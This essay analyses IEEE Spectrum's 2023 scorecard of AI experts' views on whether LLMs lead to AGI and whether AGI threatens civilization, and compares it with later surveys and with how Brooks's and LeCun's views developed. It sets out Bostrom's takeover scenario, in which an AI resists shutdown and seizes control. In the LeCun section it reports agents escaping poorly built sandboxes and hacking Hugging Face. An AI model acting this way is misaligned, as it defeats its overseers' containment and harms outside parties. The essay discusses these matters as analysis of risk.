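# IEEE Spectrum's 2023 scorecard of AI experts' views on existential risk

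## What was the scorecard, and where did it place the experts?

"The AI Apocalypse: A Scorecard" is an article by the journalists Eliza Strickland and Glenn Zorpette, published in June 2023 in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the engineering association IEEE. Its core is a table of 22 prominent people in artificial intelligence (AI). Strickland and Zorpette judged from each person's public statements whether that person thought large language models were leading to artificial general intelligence, and whether such an intelligence threatened civilization. They gave each person a yes, a no or a maybe on each question. According to *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI*, a short notice on the AI news site The Decoder, eight of the 22 believed that large language models can lead to artificial general intelligence, and four believed that such an intelligence could lead to doomsday.

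### The terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by making that prediction repeatedly, adding a short string of text each time. The procedure is the same for every subject, so a single model can draft a letter, correct a program and explain a tax form. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024), a risk analysis from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described the range of topics as "perhaps the entire breadth of contemporary human discourse". That breadth is a large part of why people began to ask whether LLMs were a step toward more general AI.

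Strickland and Zorpette used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for an AI system with "a flexible human-level intellect". Baum's definition requires advanced capabilities across a wide range of cognitive tasks but does not mention the human level. Some computer scientists require a system to be at least as capable as a human at most tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI. In a later IEEE Spectrum article, Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, recalled a panel on AGI timelines at which one speaker thought AGI might never happen and another thought it already had. Two experts could therefore agree on everything GPT-4 was able to do and still disagree about whether it pointed to AGI.

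Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The Economist, in *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, treated AI as the newest entry on a list that already included nuclear war, plagues and asteroid strikes. Strickland and Zorpette used a broader term, "civilizational havoc", which could include a collapse after which survivors rebuild. Such a collapse would not be an existential catastrophe in the strict sense. Baum also defines catastrophe broadly, to include extinction, a large fall in population, a large worldwide decline in living conditions, and large-scale suffering.

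### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months after its chatbot ChatGPT. Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had tried an early version during development. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues argued that this version already showed the first signs of AGI. Microsoft had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the paper still turned an old debate about hypothetical machines into one about a product that anyone could try. Baum saw the same change in concern about an AI takeover, which had been about imagined future systems until LLMs became arguably the first real ones to provoke it.

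About a week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter known as the pause letter. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Their reasons included machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, human obsolescence and the loss of control over civilization. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed early on, and the total later passed 30,000. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Elon Musk. No lab paused, but Strickland and Zorpette thought the letter mattered because it brought AI safety to the public's attention.

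On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The organizers kept it short because they thought experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted to make it common knowledge that a growing number shared that concern. The list of signatories opens with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio and includes the heads of three leading labs: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. More than 350 people had signed by the time The New York Times published *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They did not include Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest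 honor, with Hinton and Bengio.

Strickland and Zorpette described the signers of the two documents as overlapping groups. The overlap was only partial because the documents called for different things. The pause letter made a specific demand and supported it with a mixture of harms, most of them well short of extinction. The Statement named extinction and, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, set no specific goal beyond discussion. Hinton signed the Statement but not the letter, so the letter's list of signers lacked one of the best-known worried experts. He thought a pause unrealistic, given the competition between the United States and China. Neither document required its signers to hold any view on whether LLMs would lead to AGI.

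### How Strickland and Zorpette made the table

According to the article's introduction, Strickland and Zorpette searched news articles, social media feeds and books for public statements by the 22 experts. They then summarized what they took each person to believe and assigned a position of yes, no or maybe, using what they called their "best judgment". The introduction mentions no interviews or questionnaire. The labels are therefore the journalists' interpretations rather than the experts' own answers, which makes them limited evidence of what each expert believes.

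Strickland and Zorpette also used their own judgment in choosing the 22, whom they called "luminaries" without giving a rule for who qualified. They apologized to readers whose favorite pundit was missing and asked them to suggest names in the comments, with reasons. The magazine promised to fix the entry of any of the 22 who wrote in to say they had been misrepresented. The introduction, as it ran in June 2023, records no such correction.

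The introduction lists the scorecard's subjects as LLMs, the likelihood of an AGI, and the risk of civilizational havoc. The Decoder condensed these into two beliefs, that LLMs can lead to AGI and that AGI could lead to doomsday. These are paraphrases, not the table's headings, so their verbs are weak evidence of what a yes meant. Many people who think a catastrophe very unlikely would still grant that it could happen, yet only four of the 22 experts met the standard. This suggests that a yes meant something closer to "probably will".

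The scorecard recorded whether each expert thought LLMs were a sign of AGI, but not when they expected AGI to arrive. An expert who expected it within five years and one who expected it in fifty, by way of much-improved LLMs, could both receive a yes. The introduction does mention timing when it describes individual views.

### The range of views

On AGI, the introduction places Eliezer Yudkowsky at one end and Rodney Brooks at the other. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, took GPT-4 as a clear sign that AGI was imminent. Brooks, a roboticist who formerly directed MIT's AI laboratory, held that the field was no closer to AGI than it had been 30 years earlier. His claim implies that even GPT-4 had brought the field no closer to AGI, though LLMs could still be useful and AGI could still be possible eventually.

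On catastrophe, the two ends are the philosopher Nick Bostrom and LeCun. The introduction calls Bostrom one of the earliest "doomsayers" and summarizes an argument that he made long before GPT-4: once an AGI far exceeds human capabilities, it will probably find ways out of the digital world and destroy civilization. Baum's account of this type of scenario, which he traces to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, supplies the steps:

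1. A single AI system rapidly becomes much more capable, for example by rewriting its own code or by commandeering computing power.
2. It uses its advantage to stop people from restraining it or shutting it down, and it suppresses rival systems.
3. It then controls the world and pursues whatever objective it has.
4. If that objective does not match human values and interests, catastrophe follows, even if harm was never the aim.

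Strickland and Zorpette defined AGI as roughly human-level AI, but the danger Bostrom describes starts when a system is far beyond that level. The word "AGI" tends to obscure this condition. A person could expect human-level AI but reject Bostrom's conclusion because they doubt that it would ever race ahead in this way.

An expert who finds Bostrom's sudden scenario absurd might still worry about a slower one that Baum describes, in which no single machine seizes power. People hand more and more of the economy and its infrastructure to many connected AI systems, at first with large benefits. Eventually the systems can run without human help, people can no longer remove them without severe disruption, and humans lose the resources they need to live.

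LeCun rejected such scenarios outright, and the introduction sums up his opinion of them as "sci-fi twaddle". The phrase is the journalists', but his own language that month was hardly milder. A June 13 profile in Fortune (2023) quoted him describing AI doom prophecies as "nothing more than a new form of obscurantism". He was then preparing for a public debate on whether AI poses an existential threat. The profile presents him as an advocate of using AI to amplify human intelligence.

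The introduction places some researchers between Bostrom and LeCun. These researchers feared that GPT-4 and its successors would disrupt employment, worsen society's biases and produce propaganda, misinformation and fake media on a massive scale. Strickland and Zorpette considered these prospects extremely worrisome but not apocalyptic. That May, Goudarzi similarly distinguished the "obvious effects" of the new models from "more hypothetical, science fictionish possibilities", such as systems that develop human-like capabilities and use them for malign ends.

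The introduction names nobody in this middle group. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, voiced a similar view, though her remarks are not evidence that she was among the 22. When Hinton began to warn about AI in May 2023, she told Fortune (2023) that he was passing over discrimination, hate language and nonconsensual pornography, which were already hurting people, "to worry about something farther off". She was also upset that he had not spoken out while he had influence at Google, especially after the company's 2020 ouster of her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of LLMs.

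Mitchell's complaint is about priorities and does not depend on any estimate of the chance of extinction. The label "in between" is therefore slightly misleading, since the researchers placed there did not necessarily think catastrophe moderately likely, and many were talking about other harms altogether. Baum accepts that bias, misinformation and the exploitation of low-paid workers deserve attention, but replies that attending to them does not require ignoring takeover. That seems logically right, but it does not resolve Mitchell's practical objection, which was about how limited public attention is divided.

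### The count

The only available evidence for the placements is the introduction, which describes the positions of Yudkowsky, Brooks, Bostrom and LeCun, and The Decoder's totals for the whole group.

| Belief, as The Decoder worded it | Experts who held it | Other experts |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs can lead to AGI | 8 of 22 | 14 |
| AGI could lead to doomsday | 4 of 22 | 18 |

The right-hand column comes from subtraction and combines experts marked "no" with those marked "maybe", so the 18 experts in the second row did not all dismiss the danger. A little over a third of the group saw LLMs as a path to AGI, and fewer than one in five were a firm yes on catastrophe.

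The totals also don't show how many people were in both groups. All four who expected doomsday may have been among the eight who saw LLMs as a path to AGI, or none of them may have been, since someone can consistently think that LLMs are a dead end and that AGI built another way would be deadly. Between eight and twelve people therefore held at least one of the beliefs, and between ten and fourteen held neither firmly.

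The scorecard's four yeses are compatible with the one-sentence statement on extinction that hundreds of experts and executives had signed only weeks earlier. The signers agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority, and a person can think so while believing that the catastrophe will probably not happen. Baum argues more generally that when the possible harm is extreme, a risk can merit study even if the experts agree that it is minimal, because they may be wrong. Strickland and Zorpette could fairly have given a signer who reasoned this way a maybe, or even a no.

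## What can a yes, no or maybe tell us about an expert's beliefs?

A yes, no or maybe leaves out most of what an expert thinks about a probability. How much it leaves out depends on the cutoffs between the answers, and Strickland and Zorpette's introduction gives no probability at which a maybe became a yes.

Consider two invented experts. Expert A thinks there is a 90% chance that LLMs lead to AGI, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do. Expert B gives LLMs only a 20% chance of leading to AGI, but a 50% chance of disaster if they do. Multiplying each expert's two numbers gives the overall risk of disaster by this route:

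- Expert A: 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, or 9%
- Expert B: 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%

The two agree almost exactly on how likely LLMs are to end in disaster. But a journalist who read their interviews could reasonably mark A as a yes on AGI and a no on danger, and B as a no on AGI and a yes on danger. (B's 50% is a borderline case, so a stricter journalist might choose maybe.)

The example leaves out AGI built by other methods. Suppose B also sees a 60% chance of AGI by some other route, with the same 50% chance of disaster. That adds 30 percentage points, bringing B's total risk to 40%. A can assign at most a 10% chance to AGI by other routes, so A's total can't exceed 19%, even if disaster were certain by those routes. B's labels would be the same whether B's total was 10% or 40%.

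A maybe is harder still to interpret. It could stand for a considered 50%, or for public statements too vague or contradictory to classify.

The cutoff a journalist uses to turn probabilities into labels can determine whether most researchers appear worried or only a small minority do. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. One question asked them to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, and to estimate how likely various long-run outcomes would then be. About 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, 38% gave at least 10%, and one in ten gave at least 25%.

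The evidence chosen to support a label can also mislead. In an online discussion of the scorecard, one reader quoted, apparently from the table, Bostrom's remark that AI systems may soon "develop a conception of self as persisting through time". The words seem to come from a New York Times interview about machine sentience. If they did appear in Bostrom's row, they didn't support a label about catastrophe, because whether a system is sentient doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. The label may still have been right, since Bostrom had argued at length in *Superintelligence* that AI could be catastrophic.

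### p(doom)

Asking for a number avoids the problem of where to set the cutoffs between no, maybe and yes. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. A p(doom) of 10% is more informative than a maybe, but only if the person also specifies the outcome and the period.

Experts' probability estimates are often hard to compare. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), listed three: over 10% for human extinction within a decade (Evan Hubinger of Anthropic), 10–20% for extinction (Hinton), and 25% for things going "really, really badly" (Amodei). We can't rank the three people by pessimism from these figures. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate for the decade must put the risk for the century at least as high, but Axios gave no deadline for Hinton's estimate. Amodei's phrase could include disasters that most people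 survive, so he might put the chance of extinction well below Hinton's estimate.

Some forecasts are also conditional. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Someone could agree with him and still have a low p(doom) because they expect those methods to arrive in time.

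In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares also note that a high p(doom) is ambiguous. One person may think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, and another that it can but won't. Listeners who mistake the second belief for the first may give up on averting a preventable disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures like baseball cards. Axios wrote that a 10% figure inside a lab may be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty", so the numbers probably deserve less trust than their precision suggests.

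### From public statement to private belief

Strickland and Zorpette inferred people's beliefs from their public statements. Struckman and Kupiec (2023, *Why They're Worried*) checked a similar inference by asking signatories of the pause letter, in the weeks after it came out, why they had signed.

Struckman and Kupiec were MIT students who wrote the study for a course. They emailed the first hundred signers with public email addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 in conversation and the others through online forms. The interviewees later approved how the study represented them.

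Many signed the call for a six-month pause without agreeing with its text. Of two computer scientists who signed, Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Almost nobody had much hope that the pause would happen. They signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be cautious. Their worries included misinformation, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies.

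Struckman and Kupiec don't count how many people signed for reasons other than existential risk. The closest they come is the phrase "Nor did a large majority", which refers to envisioning the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warn about. This probably means that most contributors did not expect that scenario, but it could mean only that those who did were not a large majority. Some contributors certainly did expect it. James Koppel, who was extremely worried about existential risk, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind.

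This is a small sample of people who chose to reply. Strickland and Zorpette also had statements in the experts' own words, which are stronger evidence than a signature, so we should not assume that their labels were wrong as often as guesses based on the letter would have been. Every contributor agreed that AI development was moving too fast, so the signatures were a good guide to what these people wanted, but they did not reliably show how likely the signers thought extinction was.

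### Surveys of larger groups

Strickland and Zorpette picked their 22 experts by hand, so we can't take their totals as the opinion of the field. Several surveys have reached more people, including the one by Grace and colleagues. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes another, by a team at University College London. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports a smaller survey meant to find the beliefs behind the disagreement. In February 2026 the organizers of a meeting on existential risk also polled the AI safety leaders and thinkers who attended.

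| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | Probability of human extinction or similar outcomes from AI, in four versions | Medians of 5% or 10%; 38–51% gave at least a 10% chance |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints, of whom 3,718 answered this question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
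| Field, published 2025 | 111 experts, about two-thirds of them academics | Agreement with nine statements about AI | 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% thought such risks were overstated |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers | Probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median of 25%; answers from 5% to 95% |

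Most of the gap between the 3% in the London survey and the 38–51% in Grace and colleagues' survey probably comes from differences in the questions. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues would count that researcher only under misinformation, while Grace and colleagues would count the same person among those who gave extinction at least a 10% chance.

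Asking for one main worry also splits any sample into small groups. Even the most common answer, malicious use, came from only 11% of respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues left respondents to bring up extinction themselves, whereas Grace and colleagues asked about it directly. Grace and colleagues' results suggest that the two surveys' findings are compatible. Of the eleven worrying scenarios they asked about, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

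The 3% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. Karanam, the team's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The team put 3.4% of responses under existential risk, 4.0% under "alignment and control" and 1.0% under "disempowerment". Together these make about 8%, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is more than double the headline figure, but still a small minority.

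Grace and colleagues' percentages also have weaknesses. The researchers randomly assigned respondents different wordings of the question. The median was 5% for "future AI advances" causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but 10% when the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Adding a 100-year limit to the broader question left its median at 5%. These patterns suggest that many respondents were expressing a rough sense of alarm rather than calculating a probability. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked.

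In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will be built. This is a fair criticism of the question that produced the 38%, but it doesn't apply to the three direct questions about extinction, which made no such assumption and produced shares of 41–51%.

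Self-selection is a problem for all four surveys. Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 authors, offered payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reports that the median stayed at 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman machines, so committed worriers are unlikely to have produced the result. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors without offering payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which matches the number whose answers the team analyzed. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

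Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a major machine learning conference, along with doctoral students, personal contacts and fellows of an AI safety program. About 10% responded. Of these, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The most useful result for judging the scorecard is the overlap, since at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. It is hard to say whether such a person should be listed as a yes, a no or a maybe.

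Field also found that beliefs tended to cluster. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people can always turn off, and others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but their lack of worry could instead explain their lack of knowledge, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

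The safety leaders' median of 25% is five times the 5% that Grace and colleagues found on most of their questions. The organizers had invited people who work on existential risk, and most people who take up that work already think the risk is serious. The organizers' question also didn't mention AI, so it covered extinction from any cause. One respondent had nuclear war in mind. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

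These surveys have clear advantages over the scorecard in size and method, but I would not conclude that they make it worthless.

The scorecard appeared three months after GPT-4, and a reader could take it in within minutes. It separated two questions that p(doom) combines, so a reader could see whether an expert doubted that AGI was coming or that it would be dangerous. Experts A and B would look nearly identical in a list of p(doom) figures. The scorecard also named its subjects, so anyone could check a label against what the person had said.

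### What counts as a shift

Names also let readers check whether an expert has changed their mind, which they can't do with an anonymous survey. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of Grace and colleagues' respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%. But the 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, and many of the respondents were new, so the fall doesn't show that any particular researcher became less worried.

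A reasonable rule is to say that an expert's view has shifted only when two of their dated statements on the same question differ. Two questions are the same if they cover the same outcome, period and conditions. An expert who said "10% eventually" in 2023 and "10% within a decade" in 2026 has probably become more pessimistic about the near term, but may not have changed their estimate of the total risk.

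Changes in an expert's probability of disaster, expected date for AGI and preferred policy need separate treatment. Suppose an expert always believes that AGI, if built, has a 10% chance of causing disaster. In 2023 they put the chance of AGI within ten years at 20%, so the ten-year risk is 2%. By 2026 they put the chance of AGI within the next ten years at 80%, which raises the ten-year risk to 8%, even though they think AGI is no more dangerous than before.

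Something similar happened in Grace and colleagues' surveys. In 2022, respondents collectively gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In 2023, that date moved up to 2047, but the median answers on extinction did not change.

Policy preferences can change for reasons unrelated to either number, such as a loss of trust in AI companies. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, about 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have changed, but the questions were different, and neither was about how likely a disaster was. Someone with Koppel's 1% threshold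 could want to stop AI development while thinking that it would very probably turn out fine.

Strickland and Zorpette chose the scorecard's labels, so any comparison of an expert's earlier and later statements has to start from something the expert said or wrote around 2023, not from the label.

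## How have the sceptics' views changed since 2023?

### Rodney Brooks

Rodney Brooks is the easiest of the scorecard's experts to check, because he publishes dated predictions and grades them every January. He started on January 1, 2018, and has promised to continue for 32 years.

In 2023 Brooks held that GPT-4 had brought AGI no closer than it had been 30 years earlier. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, a post from that March, he repeated his New Year's Day advice: "We neither have super powerful AI around the corner" nor an AI-caused end of the world. He explained to IEEE Spectrum that LLMs are good at producing what an answer should sound like, which he distinguished from what an answer should be, as Tangermann reported in *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize*. Brooks did find the models "a little surprising", according to the television station KOAA, but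 he concluded that much of human language is rote. He had long complained that mistaken predictions about AI make people afraid of things that won't happen. His calm about catastrophe therefore seems to come largely from his low opinion of what the machines can do.

Brooks's 2018 predictions mostly take the form "no earlier than" a given year. A few are "by" a given year, and some are "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) is his eighth annual review. In July 2026, he graded several more predictions ahead of their dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

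| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | His date | His assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Right: it was LLMs, though he had not known it would be |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use by 2025 | Too optimistic: the conversation arrived but the lasting memory did not |
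| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026 | No demonstration yet |
| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Right, called 18 months early |
| A robot that carries packages from a vehicle into a house | In use no earlier than 2028 | Right, called 18 months early |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
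| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands humans as a six-year-old does | Not in his lifetime | Open |

Brooks concludes that his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. The robotics grades look fair. The grade in the first row is generous, because LLMs are built on deep networks, as he explains elsewhere in the review, so they are an odd example of something beyond deep learning. He also has a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to have come sooner than he predicted but that, in his view, fall short of what companies had promised. He has a point about driverless taxis, which still rely on remote human helpers, but a forecaster who grades himself and uses such a category will rarely find that he was too pessimistic.

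The larger problem is that Brooks's 2018 list contains no predictions about mathematics or programming, the fields in which AI has since advanced most, so those advances don't affect his record. He also doesn't grade his claim about GPT-4 and AGI, which was never one of the dated predictions. The closest predictions on the list are those about the mouse, the dog and the six-year-old, and he has not changed any of their dates.

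His opinion of LLMs as tools has improved. When he first tried ChatGPT on a programming job, it made up library functions, then replied that they didn't exist when he asked for the documentation. By January 2026 he was praising how quickly coding assistants had evolved and wrote that "real progress" had been made in a field he called high-impact but narrow. He credits the improvement to what he calls boxing in, meaning mechanisms around the model that limit and check its output, and he doubts that more training necessarily helps. One of his five new predictions for the period to 2036 is that companies will compete over those mechanisms.

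Brooks is no more willing to believe in rapid change than he was in 2023. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he wrote on August 1, 2026 that LLMs took sixty years of research, that software typically needs twenty years or more to spread, and that reshaping an economy takes decades. When a reader suggested that generative AI might be compressing these cycles, he replied that everyone makes the "this time is different" mistake. His argument from history is a good one about how fast businesses adopt technology, but it has less force against a claim about what a system can do in a laboratory. He wrote all of this before the mathematical results of that autumn.

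### Yann LeCun on language models

LeCun has long claimed that LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence and that stories of an AI takeover are unfounded. Listeners easily confuse these claims, but either could be true without the other.

His best-known technical argument for the first, which he presented at a debate at New York University in March 2023, is that errors accumulate. Suppose each token, the short string of text an LLM adds at each step, has a probability e of making the answer wrong, and the model can never recover. An answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has about one chance in 22,000. LeCun concluded that the design had to change.

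The design he prefers is built around a world model, a component that predicts what will happen after a given action. "You can use that for planning," he said in a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April. In outline, such a system works as follows:

1. It turns what it observes into an internal summary of the situation.
2. It considers possible actions and uses the world model to predict the situation each would lead to.
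3. It compares those predictions with its goal and picks the actions that come closest.

LeCun would train such a system on video, images, audio and scientific data rather than mainly on text. In a 2022 paper, he proposed that it predict a summary of what comes next instead of every detail. For example, a driver needs to know that the car ahead will brake, but not how each leaf on the roadside trees will move.

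LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs and build these systems. The company makes world models for industry and had raised more than $1 billion by April 2026, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). LeCun's statements on LLMs in 2026 were consistent. At Davos in January, he said that LLMs had succeeded "because language is easy", and that systems able to pass the bar exam and write code still don't cope with the physical world (Fortune, 2026). In July, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) described him as considering LLMs a dead end. He told the RAISE summit that they were essentially "completely useless" for signals such as video or industrial sensor readings, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI Labs, asked him whether today's models would lead to something like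 human-level intelligence, and he answered "Absolutely no".

LeCun now has a large financial stake in this opinion. He held it before he had a company to promote, so the money doesn't explain it, but AMI Labs' claims for its own approach deserve the same suspicion as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted in late October. They argue that a small model with well-chosen data forms a better picture of the world in this study than an LLM 660 times its size. If the result holds up, it is a reason to take world models seriously, but it doesn't establish that LLMs can't reach human-level intelligence, since a model can be worse at judging physical scenes and still improve at everything else.

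Brooks shares LeCun's doubts about LLMs but is not much impressed by world models, the proposed replacement. He grants that the hopes for them are probably reasonable, but complains that everyone who talks about them uses a different definition, chosen to suit themselves. He finds it "wacky" to spend tens of millions of dollars learning a world model from video games, since the games' source code already contains one.

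According to Imperatrice's *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (2026), Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, announced in November 2026, after AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, that superintelligence was arriving, and LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence.

His example needs some qualification, because driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities. LeCun's usual standard is "level five", a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. Brooks's account of a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 shows that cars are still far from meeting it. Cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, came to thousands of dark traffic lights and asked remote staff to confirm what to do. The staff couldn't keep up, and stationary Waymos blocked the intersections.

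### LeCun on takeover

LeCun's view on catastrophe has also hardly changed. In June 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was a projection of human nature onto machines. In other words, a system could be very intelligent without wanting to dominate. On October 1, 2026, Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and noted that this set him apart from Hinton and Bengio.

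In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and escaped only because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

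LeCun may well be right about the cause, in which case the incidents are no evidence that machines want power. But the argument for takeover, as Baum describes it, requires only a capable system with an objective and people who fail to contain it. LeCun also told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If the labs can't build a sound sandbox for today's agents, knowing that a good engineer could have prevented an accident is only modestly reassuring about stronger agents.

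LeCun's doubts about LLMs don't fill this gap. A system that can't drive a car could still do serious damage through computer networks. If AMI Labs succeeds, it will have built machines that predict the consequences of their actions and plan toward a goal, the kind Bostrom was writing about. LeCun would answer that engineers will choose the goals and build in limits. But this assumes that people will do their jobs well, and the failure of LLMs would not make that assumption more likely to be true.

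His targets have changed. In 2023 he attacked doom prophecies in general, but by 2026 he was calling Amodei "deluded" and attacking effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who work on AI risk, as "super toxic". He also said that warnings from Amodei and Altman frighten the public and are terrible marketing for the industry. These criticisms have no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

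### LLMs since GPT-4

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open mathematical problems, all by one unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven, using about three hours of ordinary computing per result. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by searching through cases. Most of the others proved or disproved a general statement by argument. One mathematician quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) said that a human who had done this would instantly receive a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

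Six weeks later the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. His title mocks the 2021 phrase "stochastic parrots", which portrays LLMs as stitching words together without understanding. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof, according to Zvi (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. AI agents also now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

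These results are hard to reconcile with Brooks's remark about answers that only sound right, because Lean rejects a proof that only sounds right. They also show the weakness in LeCun's formula, which assumes that a model can't recover from an error. If the error rate is still one in a thousand, but a checker examines the answer every 100 tokens and sends back any stretch that contains a mistake, each attempt at a stretch is right about 90% of the time. A stretch then needs about 1.1 attempts on average, so the 10,000-token answer that had one chance in 22,000 of being right takes roughly a tenth more work than it would take a model that never erred.

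Brooks could fairly reply that a checker is the sort of boxing in he has been recommending. But a checker only rejects bad steps. Something still has to find a solution, and human mathematicians had not found one for these problems.

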